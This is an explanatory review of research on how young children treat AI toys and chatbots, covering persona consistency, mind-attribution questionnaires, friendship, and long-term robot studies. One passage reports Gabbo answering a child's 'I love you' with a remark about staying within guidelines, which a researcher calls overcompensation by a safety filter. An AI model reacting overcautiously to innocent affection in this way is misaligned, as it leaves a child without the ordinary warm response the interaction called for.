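In 34 of the 36 continuity episodes, the child corrected the toy. One wrote, "Your name is Will," and later asked the toy its name to check whether it remembered. Children pressed harder when the toy wouldn't cooperate. When one toy refused to make a child happy, the child replied, "listen yes you can". Another child accused a toy of lying when it denied that the caterpillar had eaten on Thursday.

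Only three episodes led a child back to the settings. Correcting the toy in conversation is quicker and is what one would do with a person, but in ToyTalk these corrections were less likely to last than a change to the settings because they depended on the recent messages and the summary. The children had no obvious way of knowing this.

Even the settings didn't always give the toy the character a child wanted. One child made the toy a fisherman and asked, "Are you a fisherman?", but it said no. The child rewrote its purpose and asked, "What about now?" That failed too, so the child rewrote it again. Among the older pupils' chatbots, Ozturk and colleagues judged that only 45% of replies fitted the stated purpose, while 69% fitted the persona. The questions may explain part of that gap, because a fisherman chatbot has little opportunity to show its purpose when asked to multiply 16 by 17.

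ToyTalk probably made continuity worse by using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small for an LLM. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) compared models from the same family, including a Llama model of that size, and found that the larger ones generally kept an assigned persona more consistently. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters for more than 100 exchanges. All the characters gradually became more like an ordinary assistant, even in the larger models, though the change was smaller there. It was greater when users set tasks than when they asked the character about itself. The ToyTalk children averaged only 37 messages each, so the weak model is a bigger concern there than gradual loss of character, which matters more for a toy that a child keeps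 for months.

Some of the errors were deliberate. On the third day of the second week, before a lesson on AI mistakes, the teachers' version of the program switched on a hidden mode. A model graded each child's settings for clarity, specific rules and coherence. If any grade was low, another step altered details in the toy's replies. For example, it could change the number of apples a caterpillar ate from three to five. Improving the settings stopped these errors, but the screen didn't show that the mode was on. Because the altered details could include names, some of the 58 clashes may have been deliberate. Xiao and colleagues don't separate those from the toy's unintended errors.

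They interpret the children's corrections in terms of what they call interactional commitments, which are properties that a child has established, by design or in conversation, and expects the toy to keep. A toy named Mia has to remember its name and also keep the same job, tastes and history. The character can still gain new details, as Stitch did when he acquired a sister, but the child expects them to fit the old ones.

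The logs are good evidence that children had expectations of the character, since children who didn't care about the toy's name would be unlikely to have corrected it and then checked. They are weaker evidence of where those expectations come from. Xiao and colleagues suggest that helping to create a character makes a child expect the toy to stay consistent with it, but every child in their study had created one, so there is no comparison group. In the study by Dangol and colleagues, Elias also corrected Grok about pre-K, although that was the only detail he had designed. Perhaps one detail is enough, or perhaps children correct any talking thing that gets its own story wrong. Giving half a class ready-made characters and letting the other half write their own would help settle this.

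## Do children think the toy can perceive, think and feel?

A child who insists that a toy's name is Will cares who the toy is, but she may not think the toy minds when people get its name wrong. Researchers mostly study such beliefs by asking children about them. They have asked about robots and smart speakers for years, and have recently begun to ask about chatbots that run on LLMs. The closest of these studies to an AI toy used a talking red panda on a screen.

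### Twenty-five questions about a mind

The interview in the panda study was the Attribution of Mental States questionnaire. Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, explain how it works. A child looks at a picture, say of a robot, and answers 25 questions with yes or no. There are five questions in each of five domains:

- perceptive (can it see or hear?)
- emotive (can it be happy or sad?)
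- intentions and desires (can it want or prefer something?)
- imaginative (can it pretend or make a joke?)
- epistemic, which means to do with knowledge (can it understand or learn?)

Each yes scores one point, so the robot gets 0 to 5 in each domain and 0 to 25 overall. For comparison, the child answers the same questions about a picture of a person. The whole interview takes about ten minutes.

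Suppose a researcher tries this on Lena, the invented seven-year-old with the talking rocket. Her equally invented cousin Theo answers about the same rocket.

| Domain | Lena | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | 2 | 4 |
| Emotive | 0 | 5 |
| Intentions and desires | 2 | 4 |
| Imaginative | 4 | 0 |
| Epistemic | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **13** |

Lena thinks the rocket is a clever machine that hears her, knows a lot and tells jokes. Theo thinks it is more like a baby, which gets sad and wants things but doesn't understand much. Their total scores are identical, so you couldn't tell from the totals which of them would worry about leaving the rocket alone overnight.

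In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked adults to compare the minds of characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself. Adults thought the baby had plenty of experience and little agency, while the robot had some agency and hardly any experience. This distinction fits the cousins well, and Lena sees her rocket much as those adults saw the robot.

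The distinction matters because people tend to blame things that have agency and protect things that have experience. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car and a chimpanzee equally responsible for harm, though presumably few of them worried that the car could be hurt.

The questionnaire's five domains don't fit neatly into these two dimensions. Sadness is experience and understanding is mostly agency, but wanting something involves a bit of both. The five domains may not measure five separate things, either. Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, tested a later 23-question version on Italian adults, whose answers fell into three groups: the senses, unpleasant mental states, and pleasant or neutral ones. Children's answers may group differently,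 but it is safer to treat the domain scores as a rough description than as evidence of how children divide up a mind.

Scores from different papers can also look comparable when they aren't. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) asked the same number of questions but followed every yes with "How much? A little bit or very much?", which doubles the maximum score to 50. Lena's score of 13 could rise to as much as 26 even if she thought exactly the same things.

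The comparison with a person has another weakness. The right answer to all 25 questions about a person is yes. Some young children say yes to almost anything an adult asks, and a child like that would give both the person and the robot a perfect score. The comparison can't distinguish that child from one who thinks the robot has a full human mind.

### A red panda called Fluffo

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) used the questionnaire with 23 children aged 5 and 6. They released the study as a preprint in December 2025, titled *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, and a journal published it in June 2026 as *Young Children's Anthropomorphism of an AI-Powered Conversational Agent*. Only two of the children had used a chatbot and only one had used a smart toy, but 21 used smart speakers, 12 of them daily.

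Fluffo was a red panda with an animated face, and GPT-4 generated its speech. The researchers introduced it as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. It greeted the children by name and swapped questions with them about things like favourite foods. Each child then spent five minutes with a parent drawing a picture to base a story on.

Each child told the story in three sessions of up to ten minutes, one with Fluffo, one with the parent and one with both. This design was partly meant to compare a machine with a very familiar person. The researchers varied the order of the first two sessions but always put the joint one last. A researcher checked that each of Fluffo's replies was appropriate before the computer spoke it. No one checks an AI toy's replies this way at home, so Fluffo may have seemed more sensible than such a toy would.

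Afterwards the children answered the questionnaire about Fluffo and about their parent. These are the average scores out of 5, from the 20 or 21 children who answered each set.

| Domain | Fluffo | Parent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | 4.00 | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| Emotive | 3.57 | 4.86 | 1.29 |
| Imaginative | 3.71 | 4.57 | 0.86 |
| Epistemic | 4.44 | 4.85 | 0.41 |

The children gave Fluffo, a cartoon panda, high scores. Feelings scored lowest, but even there children said yes to more than three of the five questions on average. They disagreed much more about feelings than about knowledge. Scores for emotions ranged from 0 to 5, whereas no child gave Fluffo less than 2 for knowing and learning.

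Parents scored higher than Fluffo in every domain. The difference was largest for feelings and smallest for knowledge, as you would expect if children saw Fluffo as having more agency than experience. But the variation between domains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05), and there were few children, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

The table omits intentions and desires because more than half of the children (12 of 23) lacked complete data for that domain. This is unfortunate, because the robots in the study by Manzi and colleagues scored highest there. The domain is also very relevant to toys. A child might think that Miko 3 knows a lot without thinking that it wants her to stay, and Kim and colleagues can't tell us how often this happens.

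The high perceptive score is less surprising given that Fluffo did take in what the children said, and a light came on when it was ready to listen. "It can hear me" is a reasonable description of that. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2022) suggests that some apparent anthropomorphism may reflect researchers' own idea of what only humans can do, which children who grew up with talking machines may not share. But hearing alone can't account for an average score of 4 out of 5.

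Alternatively, the children may have been answering about the panda rather than the software. A real red panda can see, hear and get frightened. A child who had just heard that Fluffo lived in the mountains might say yes, the character could do all of these things, whether or not she believed the machine could.

The same ambiguity would arise with Grem or Gabbo, which have names and friends. Unlike a plush toy, Fluffo had a moving face and gaze, which probably raised its score for seeing. But children can squeeze and tickle a plush toy, as Elias did, so they might be more inclined to think that it can feel touch than that Fluffo can.

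### Talking to it, with and without a parent

Kim and colleagues expected children who credited Fluffo with more of a mind to talk with it more. They measured talk as the number of conversational turns (a remark from one side and a response from the other) divided by session length. Children's scores for how much of a mind they thought Fluffo had did not predict this rate, whether the child was alone with it or a parent joined in.

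The scores also did not predict which session a child liked best. Of the 19 children who answered, eight preferred the session with only Fluffo, seven preferred the one with both Fluffo and the parent, and four preferred the one with only the parent. For a future story, 10 of the 20 who answered wanted both.

This is weak evidence that beliefs about a toy's mind make no difference to how children talk to it. A study this small can detect only fairly strong links. Counting turns is also a crude measure of engagement, because a child listening happily to a long story would count as barely engaged. Sessions with a parent had more than four times as many turns for their length as sessions with Fluffo, which produced whole stories at a time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a child who talks a lot to a toy must think it has a mind.

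The children also wore caps for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to estimate changes in blood oxygen. More oxygen suggests the brain tissue underneath is working harder. The researchers were particularly interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people work out what others know or intend. They analysed data from 18 children, having excluded the others because of movement or missing data.

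In the right half of that area, children who gave Fluffo higher perceptive scores had more activity when they were alone with it. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The relation reversed when the parent joined in (−0.66), and there was none in the session with only the parent. The overall pattern held after correcting for testing several brain regions and adjusting for the children's age and sex.

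Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear tries harder to work out what it is doing. A parent's presence may plausibly reduce this effort, because the parent can explain odd replies and say what the machine can and can't do.

However, the two correlations, the rise without a parent and the fall with one, are not independent findings. The researchers measured a child's activity in each session against the child's average across all three, so a child who was above that average with Fluffo alone had to be below it in at least one other session.

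The joint session also came last every time. By then the children had usually met Fluffo twice, once in the introduction and once for a story, and they may have got used to it or been tired. Running the joint session first for half the children would have separated the effect of familiarity from that of the parent's help.

Children with more activity in this area when alone with Fluffo also tended to say they felt more scared at the end of the visit. I'd be cautious about this result because hardly any children were scared. The average rating was 1.27 and the highest was 4, so a few children could have produced the whole correlation. The researchers asked about mood only once, after the session with the parent, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

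All 23 children were white, and 19 of the parents had at least a bachelor's degree. Families differ in how they talk about machines, and a child whose parents work with chatbots may hear different explanations of Fluffo from one whose parents have never used them. The study describes one small group in detail, so its figure of 3.57 out of 5 does not show how much feeling five-year-olds in general attribute to AI.

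### Clever, but does it have feelings?

Studies of older devices also found that children at least sometimes separate thinking from feeling. Andries and Robertson (2023) asked children aged 6 to 11 in Scotland about smart speakers in their homes. Most overestimated the speakers' intelligence but were unsure whether the speakers had feelings. The paper's title quotes one answer, "Alexa doesn't have that many feelings". These speakers predated the versions built on LLMs. An AI toy that says it would be sad if the child left gives the child far more reason to think it has feelings.

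Children's beliefs also depend on the type of device. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *Minds of Machines*, compared children's beliefs about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot NAO. According to the summary in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), children thought that Alexa had more human-like thoughts and emotions than Roomba did. Roomba moves around by itself and Alexa doesn't, so talking seems to influence these judgements more than moving does. That is some reason to expect children to attribute human-like thoughts and emotions to a motionless plush toy that talks well.

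The evidence on whether children think newer systems have feelings is mixed. *Empathy or Utility*, a 2025 study, randomly assigned 80 children aged 4 to 8 to tell stories with either a person or an AI partner. The children thought that both deserved good treatment, the person because people have needs and feelings, and the AI so that it would keep working. They denied that the AI could have feelings or basic physical needs.

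That is nearly the opposite of what the children said about Fluffo, although both groups had been telling stories with a machine and their ages overlapped. Some of the difference may come from the questions. A child can say yes to "can it be sad?" without giving a reason, but a child asked why it's wrong to be mean to a machine has to come up with one, and may not think of sadness. Fluffo's face and home in the mountains could also have made its feelings easier to imagine. The older children in the 2025 study may also have been more sceptical than any of the children in Kim's study.

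*Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* also cites work in which children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI more as a tool for making things than as something capable of human emotions. This finding probably applies less well to AI toys than the one about Fluffo does, because a program that makes pictures on request is more of a tool than Gabbo is.

Children may also misjudge what kind of mind a machine has, even when they are right that it stores information. In one experiment, adults recognised that two conversational devices might share the same "belief", since one can have access to what the other has heard. Children aged 3 to 8 treated the devices like two people, and by age 5 they expected each device to have its own belief. A child who whispers a secret to Grem may therefore assume that Grok doesn't know it, which could be wrong because both toys send recordings to the same company.

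### Five-year-olds and nine-year-olds

Younger children generally attribute more of a mind to machines than older children do. Kim and colleagues cite several pieces of evidence for this, including a study of a voice assistant by Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021). Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir found the same across the three devices they studied. But the size and pattern of the age difference depend on what researchers ask.

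Manzi and colleagues analysed the answers of 144 Italian children aged 5, 7 and 9. Each child judged a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots, either NAO, which has legs and fingers, or the more mechanical Robovie, which has wheels and no hands. None of the children met a robot or heard one speak. Averaged across ages and domains, the person scored 4.6 out of 5 and the robots scored 2.7.

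The five-year-olds gave the robots slightly higher scores than the older children did. They gave 0.44 more points per domain than the seven-year-olds and 0.62 more than the nine-year-olds. Over the whole questionnaire, that is about two more yeses out of 25 than the seven-year-olds and three more than the nine-year-olds. The seven- and nine-year-olds didn't differ reliably.

The five-year-olds gave the machine higher scores and the *person* lower scores than the older children did. Part of the reason for this smaller gap may be that they found the questions hard.

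Feelings were an exception to the general pattern. The five-year-olds attributed fewer emotions to NAO than the older children did, because they were less willing to say that it could be angry, sad or afraid. Manzi and colleagues suggest that they saw it as a good playmate with only nice feelings. If that is right, an always cheerful AI toy may fit a five-year-old's idea of a robot. The children who tried to get Curio's toys to be mad were older, aged 6 to 11.

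Appearance mattered more with age. Five-year-olds rated NAO above Robovie only for perceiving and knowing, while the older children did so in every domain except imagination. The nine-year-olds were more selective, but they still attributed quite a lot to a robot that looked more human, which doesn't fit well with the idea that children simply become more sceptical as they grow up. A plush rocket has little human about it except its voice, and ratings based on pictures can't show how much a voice would have changed the children's minds.

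Another questionnaire, reported in *Imagining Others' Minds* (2018), produced different results. In it, 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9 rated animals, technology and nature on a scale from 0 to 3. The study reports no age difference in the combined score for technology and nature, which averaged only 0.59. For animals, the five-year-olds gave lower scores than the nine-year-olds, 1.26 against 1.90. Young children evidently don't attribute minds to everything more freely than older ones do. However, because technology and nature were scored together, the answers about nature could have hidden a real decline with age for talking machines.

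Kim and colleagues found no link with age, but the oldest child in their study was only 20 months older than the youngest. No study here followed the same children over time. A nine-year-old in 2020 had grown up with different machines from a nine-year-old now, so part of any age difference may be due to the machines children grew up with.

### Do children go through stages?

San Hong, Yejin Kang and Woojin Park of Seoul National University have proposed an explanation of how such views develop. It builds on Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who argued that children's thinking passes through distinct stages. Piaget also described animism, the tendency of young children to treat objects as alive or conscious. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, summarise the proposal, which has three stages:

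1. At the preoperational stage (in Piaget's scheme, from about 2 to 6 or 7), the user thinks of the AI as alive and treats it as a social peer.
2. At the concrete operational stage (up to about 11 or 12), the user understands what the AI is useful for but not how it works.
3. At the formal operational stage (from about 12), the user can reason abstractly about the computation underneath.

People move up a stage when the AI surprises them. When it breaks down or makes something up, its behaviour conflicts with the user's idea of it, and the user has to change that idea. On this account, a five-year-old who thinks Grok has feelings is applying the best theory she has, rather than making a random mistake, and Grok's failures will eventually force her to improve that theory.

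This paper was for a 2025 workshop that invited early-stage work, according to the workshop's page, KAIST's *Human-Centric AI* (2025). Its proposal still needs testing, and the evidence on children's ages offers a partial test.

The Italian results fit the stage theory quite well. The robots' scores fell between ages 5 and 7, about when the first stage should end, and then barely changed between 7 and 9, when children should remain in a single stage. A theory of steady learning would predict a more even decline.

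The type of device mattered, and it mattered more for older children. This is harder to explain if seven-year-olds have reached the stage of seeing AI as a useful tool, because whether a robot has fingers or wheels shouldn't then matter much. Fluffo also seems to have been both a peer and a tool to the same five- and six-year-olds, who were confident about its knowledge but divided about its feelings.

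In eight of the 35 studies of children with LLM chatbots that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children similarly combined technical knowledge with treating the chatbot socially. A child might say that the chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask whether it feels happy. Some of the children who saw a chatbot as both made by people and able to think for itself were in studies that included the youngest stage. If that is common, children tend to add a new view to their earlier one rather than replace it.

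The review can't settle the matter, because only a fifth of its studies included preoperational children. Jayathilake and Ma also assigned each study to every stage its participants spanned, so a remark by an eight-year-old in a study of ages 5 to 8 could count as evidence about both the first and second stages. This way of counting may explain some of the overlap when they report that a behaviour occurs at all three stages.

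The proposal's weakest claim is that failures push children towards a better understanding. Some children in the reviewed studies said a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or even dead, explanations that make the machine *more* like a living thing. The ToyTalk children, too, mostly responded to contradictions by correcting the toy, as they would a forgetful friend. A failure may well make a child think again, but an adult probably has to provide the better explanation.

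Piaget's stages of animism also have critics. In *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, Airenti (2018) points out that adults too talk as if inanimate things had intentions, for example when they complain that the rain is spoiling their gardening on purpose. Airenti objects to treating everything children say about the sun and moon as a belief, and the same objection applies to what they say about a toy.

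A teaching study gives further reason to doubt that age sets a firm limit. In MIT Media Lab's *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 80 children aged 4 to 6 learned about several kinds of AI, including a simple generative kind that long predated today's chatbots. The researchers concluded that development "was not a bottleneck" for understanding it. Children who understand how a program follows rules may still think it has feelings, but they understand more than you would expect of children at the first stage.

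The accompanying paper, *A is for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions earlier research in which programming a robot led children to think of it more as a mechanism and less as a mind. The change didn't carry over to new robots, as it should have if the children had moved up a general stage. A child who has worked out that Grok is a computer program might therefore start again with a talking bear.

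## Do children treat the toy as a friend?

Companies that sell AI toys often use the word "friend". Miko's tagline is "Built to be your new best friend", according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Young children use the word freely too, and a four-year-old may use it for a child she has just met. The most direct evidence on how children this young treat an AI toy comes from the Cambridge study of Gabbo, which Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published in March 2026.

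### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In spring 2025, Goodacre and Gibson filmed 14 children aged 3 to 5 playing with Gabbo, a plush robot with large eyes. They worked with Babyzone, an early-years charity, at children's centres in London, focusing on areas with high levels of disadvantage. Each child played with the toy for 6 to 15 minutes, according to a summary by AcademicJobs. In *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, Restin (2026) compares Gabbo to a blue Game Boy with legs.

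The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent. Three-year-olds rarely say much when an adult asks their opinion, so the children also drew pictures to discuss with the interviewer.

The children were meeting the toy for the first time, in short sessions with adults close by. All 14 had a Gabbo that talked, and there was no comparison group with the same toy switched off. This especially limits what we can learn from the study about affection, because small children hug and kiss plenty of toys that don't talk.

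### "Gabbo, I love you"

The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. One child suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Most of the children liked the toy, Restin reports, though some didn't enjoy playing with it and complained that it misunderstood them.

*A super-duper awesome pet*, the preprint about the play sessions, also reports that children were curious about what the toy could perceive. That fits with the five- and six-year-olds who gave Fluffo, the red panda on a screen, high scores for seeing and hearing. Gabbo can't see or walk, but the child who suggested hide-and-seek may have thought that it could look for her. Or she may have planned to do the looking on its behalf, as children do with a teddy.

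The best-known exchange involved a girl the researchers call Charlotte. She cuddled the toy and said "Gabbo, I love you", and it responded by talking about keeping interactions within the guidelines. (Cambridge gives her age as five, Restin as four.) Restin blames this reply on the child-safety filter of the OpenAI model behind the toy. In an interview for Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), Gibson said the reply might be a case of "overcompensation". She doesn't think a toy should say "I love you" back. She would prefer it to call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug, though she would want to test that answer with families first.

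The reply may not have hurt Charlotte. At her age she probably didn't understand "adhere to the guidelines" at all, and she may have heard it as one of several odd remarks the toy made. She also got Gabbo to join in an imaginary spaceship race, shared the countdown with it, and drew a picture of it dancing. Restin says she really liked the toy.

A three-year-old called Joshua told Gabbo that he was sad. The toy answered that it was a happy little bot and suggested changing the subject. According to Dezeen, it had misheard him as saying "you're sad". The reply would have been reasonable if he had asked about its mood. But Joshua couldn't know about the mishearing, so to him the toy had responded to his sadness by saying how happy it was.

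Goodacre worries that children will take feelings like this to a toy instead of a grown-up, and then get no comfort from either. The study can't show whether that happens, because a parent was there throughout. It shows that a child may mention sadness to an AI toy within 15 minutes of meeting it.

### Invisible friends and stuffed animals

The preprint's title uses the word "pet", which presumably came from one of the children or parents. A pet is different from a friend. People love their pets, but they also feed them, put them to bed and decide when they go out.

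Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction between two kinds of imaginary companion. Tracy Gleason, who studies both, explains them in Science Friday's *What Should I Do If My Child Has an Imaginary Friend?* One kind is invisible, and may be a person, an animal, a ghost or, for one child Gleason met, a shadow with a life of its own. The other is a personified object, such as a doll or stuffed animal, that a child imagines is alive and treats as somebody.

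In 2000, Gleason, Anne Sebanc and Willard Hartup published interviews with the mothers of 78 preschool children. The mothers mostly described their children's relationships with invisible companions as sociable and friendly. Personified objects were more like dependants, and the children usually looked after them. Children often began to personify a toy simply because somebody had given it to them, whereas mothers tended to think that an invisible friend met a need for a relationship.

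An AI toy, like a personified object, arrives whether or not the child was looking for company. One family's experience suggests that children may also treat it like a personified object. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a five-year-old and a six-year-old with an AI stuffed toy they had named Gremmy. The children tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed among their other stuffed animals. When its battery ran out, it told them to find a charger, and the five-year-old searched the house for one. The children were nurturing Gremmy, much as the mothers in 2000 described. Unlike most teddies, though, Gremmy also taught one of them something, which she mentioned days later.

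Other behaviour looks more like friendship. Charlotte raced Gabbo to space as a fellow pilot, and hide-and-seek is a game for equals. Among the older children in earlier studies, Elias put Grok in pre-K like a little brother, while the children who designed toys in ToyTalk mostly wanted something that would help them or keep them company. Children also form a range of ties with chatbots that have no physical toy. Of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, eight reported friendships or peer bonds, from early childhood to adolescence, and three reported children who saw the chatbot as something like a parent.

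A toy's physical form may encourage children to care for it, and conversation may encourage them to treat it as a companion. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving some children a talking plush toy, some the same toy silent, and some only the voice, then counting how many in each group feed it and how many ask it to play.

Unlike either kind of imaginary companion, Gabbo can refuse to be looked after, because the child doesn't decide what it says. It did this when a girl tried to put it to bed.

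The research on imaginary companions is fairly reassuring. Children don't seem to invent them because they can't make real friends, and in one study, children with imaginary companions were as good as other children at telling fantasy from reality. Their descriptions of the companion were also as stable over about seven months as children's descriptions of real friends. It is therefore within the ordinary range for a four-year-old to love something that isn't a person for months.

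The 2000 study relied on mothers' descriptions, and a mother sees only some of what happens between a child and a bear. Family background may also matter. *Prevalence of imaginary companions among Chinese children aged 4 to 6 years*, a study of 266 children, found more play with imaginary companions in the highest income group than in the lowest. If that holds in London, the children Goodacre and Gibson filmed may not be typical in how they treat a pretend companion.

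### What a preschooler needs from a friend

When the psychologist Robert Selman interviewed children about friendship, those under about six mostly described a friend as somebody they were playing with at the time, or who lived nearby. Gabbo can easily meet that standard while a child is playing with it. Gleason told Science Friday that children take a while to work out what friendship is and how it differs from relationships with adults or siblings. If a three-year-old says "Gabbo is my friend", she may mean only that she is having fun with it.

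Carollee Howes, who studied friendships among toddlers and preschoolers, counted two children as friends if they preferred each other to other children, enjoyed each other's company and could play together with some skill.

An AI toy does best on enjoyment, at least on the child's side, since most of the children in London had a good time.

Skilled play was less consistent. The countdown with Charlotte worked because she and the toy each picked up where the other had left off. But much of the time, the toy talked over children, missed their interruptions, and handled pretend play and groups poorly.

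Unlike a friend, the toy has no preference for a particular child. In a nursery with twenty children, being chosen is a large part of what makes having a friend pleasant, and it hurts when the friend chooses somebody else. Gabbo responds to whoever is speaking and is equally friendly to everyone. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, so it could hardly have preferred the child. A toy that recognised its owner's voice and stored facts about her could give a better impression of having chosen her, but its friendliness would still come from its instructions and would be the same for the next owner.

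Friends also quarrel. Hartup and his colleagues watched nursery-school children and found that friends argued about as often as other pairs, but were more willing to back down and more likely to carry on playing together afterwards. Shah and Murphy-Reuter think this kind of friction is valuable because a child who has upset a friend has to notice the hurt, see the friend's side and put things right. They point out that an AI system has no needs of its own and doesn't have to be comforted.

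This is a good argument against replacing other children with the toy, but a weaker one against the toy itself, because a teddy doesn't have hurt feelings either, and few people think teddies stunt a child's social development. An AI toy may differ from a teddy because it converses well enough to take up time the child would otherwise spend with people. Finding out whether it does would require observing children at home over weeks and months.

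### Living with a robot

Long-term studies of children and robots began well before LLMs. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) analysed an experiment in which 17 children aged 4 to 6 met a robot eight times over about two months, at two preschools in the Boston area. In each 10- to 15-minute session, the robot, a furry green dragon called Green, chatted with the child, told stories about scenes on a tablet and invited the child to tell some too.

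A woman had recorded all of Green's lines, with the pitch raised to sound more like a child. A hidden operator listened to the child and played the lines at sensible moments, so Green was probably much better company than a toy that interrupts.

Over the sessions, children used more of the robot's words and phrases in their stories. Those who copied more phrases also did better on a vocabulary test at the end. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal measured rapport, a warm and easy connection between two people, by how closely the child's use of small words such as "and" or "the" came to match the robot's. Children who matched it more closely were also more likely to use the robot's content words.

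Children's copying of the robot's phrases is only indirect evidence of a bond. People tend to talk like those they get on with, but children also pick up phrases from stories they hear, including stories from a loudspeaker. A photograph from the study is almost as persuasive. It shows a girl who turned the robot and its tablet around so she could sit next to it rather than across the table.

*Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) reports a larger experiment by the same researchers, in which 86 children aged 3 to 8 each had a single session with a robot. For some of the children, the robot adjusted its way of speaking to match theirs, explained that it had trouble hearing, or did both. According to the later paper, these two features made children happier during the session and more accepting of the robot. Gabbo also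 had trouble hearing but never explained this, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen.

*ELLA* (2026) is the closest thing to a long-term study of an AI toy. Ten children aged 4 to 6 kept a storytelling robot at home for eight days. The robot had moving arms, an animated face and a plush covering. GPT-5 wrote its stories in advance, and another LLM generated what the robot said when it discussed them with the children. The robot is more limited than an AI toy because it talks mainly about the stories and tells at most four a day.

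When the researchers took an early version of the robot to families, several children called it "scary" or said they disliked how it looked, and they answered its questions by talking to a parent instead. The robot took about ten seconds to reply, which probably also put them off. The researchers made it faster, brighter and softer, and let each child choose and attach its face. Children then became more willing to talk to the robot directly.

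During the eight days at home, children used the finished robot on an average of 5.9 days, though one child used it on only two. At the end, they gave "I like ELLA" an average of 4.1 out of 5 and "I like talking to ELLA" 3.9. These scores are high, but they may be inflated because a researcher read the questions aloud and small children like to please.

In their diaries, parents gave 77 answers about who or what had started a session, citing a parent's prompting in 34, a scheduled routine in 19 and the child in 16. They described the child's mood as neutral 23 times and excited 20 times. Children seem to have treated the sessions more like a bedtime story, which most enjoy but some need reminding about, than a visit from a best friend. However, the researchers had asked parents to aim for a story a day, so parents may have started some sessions that the child would otherwise have asked for.

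*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), another home study, gives more support to Goodacre's worry about children confiding in machines. Families had a robot that ran on an LLM, and the children often gave it fuller answers than they gave their parents. The researchers were concerned that a child who tells the robot about her day might tell her parents less, but they didn't find that this had happened. A more innocent explanation for the fuller answers is that a parent who asks about school at 6 p.m. is often also cooking and already knows who everyone is, while the robot has no such background and waits for the answer.

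Nobody seems to have followed children who own an AI toy for several months. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their ToyTalk study, which ran for a few weeks of summer school, can't show how relationships develop with longer use, and the Cambridge preprint calls for research on this. The field has little work on relationships in general. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI. Only 5.26% dealt with how AI affects relationships and attachment, which would be two of 38.

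### When Moxie's maker closed

Moxie was a small robot with an animated face, made by the Californian company Embodied for children aged 5 to 10. It cost about $800 and depended on remote servers, including for the LLM that generated much of its conversation. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and warned owners that their robots would probably stop working.

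Parents posted videos of children crying at the news that Embodied, the company that made the Moxie robot, was closing, and journalists wrote about the videos. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. It later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home, which kept some Moxies working.

The videos show that at least a few children were very upset, but not how many or for how long. Parents are much more likely to film a sobbing child than one who isn't upset, and journalists are more likely to write about the sobbing child. Nobody had measured how attached the children were before the announcement, and nobody appears to have interviewed them a month later. Children also sob over a lost teddy, so tears alone don't show that the toy was more of a friend to them than a teddy would be.

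Losing Moxie was unlike losing a teddy on a train, though, because the robot was still on the shelf, undamaged but silent. A child supplies an ordinary bear's voice herself and can keep doing so until she loses interest, whatever happens to the manufacturer. But an AI toy's voice belongs to a company, which can change it, charge for it or switch it off.

The ELLA researchers had to take their robot away from ten children after only eight days, so they planned parting gifts. Each child, and any siblings, got a printed photo of themselves with the robot and a small 3D-printed ELLA to keep.

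### Is friendship a suitable job for a toy?

Besides filming the play sessions, the Cambridge team consulted people who work with young children. It surveyed early-years practitioners (39 of them, according to AcademicJobs), held focus groups and ran a workshop. Leaders from 19 children's charities also took part. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the preprint about this consultation, reports that participants could imagine AI toys helping with language and communication but felt that social roles such as friendship would not be appropriate. They also feared unknown effects.

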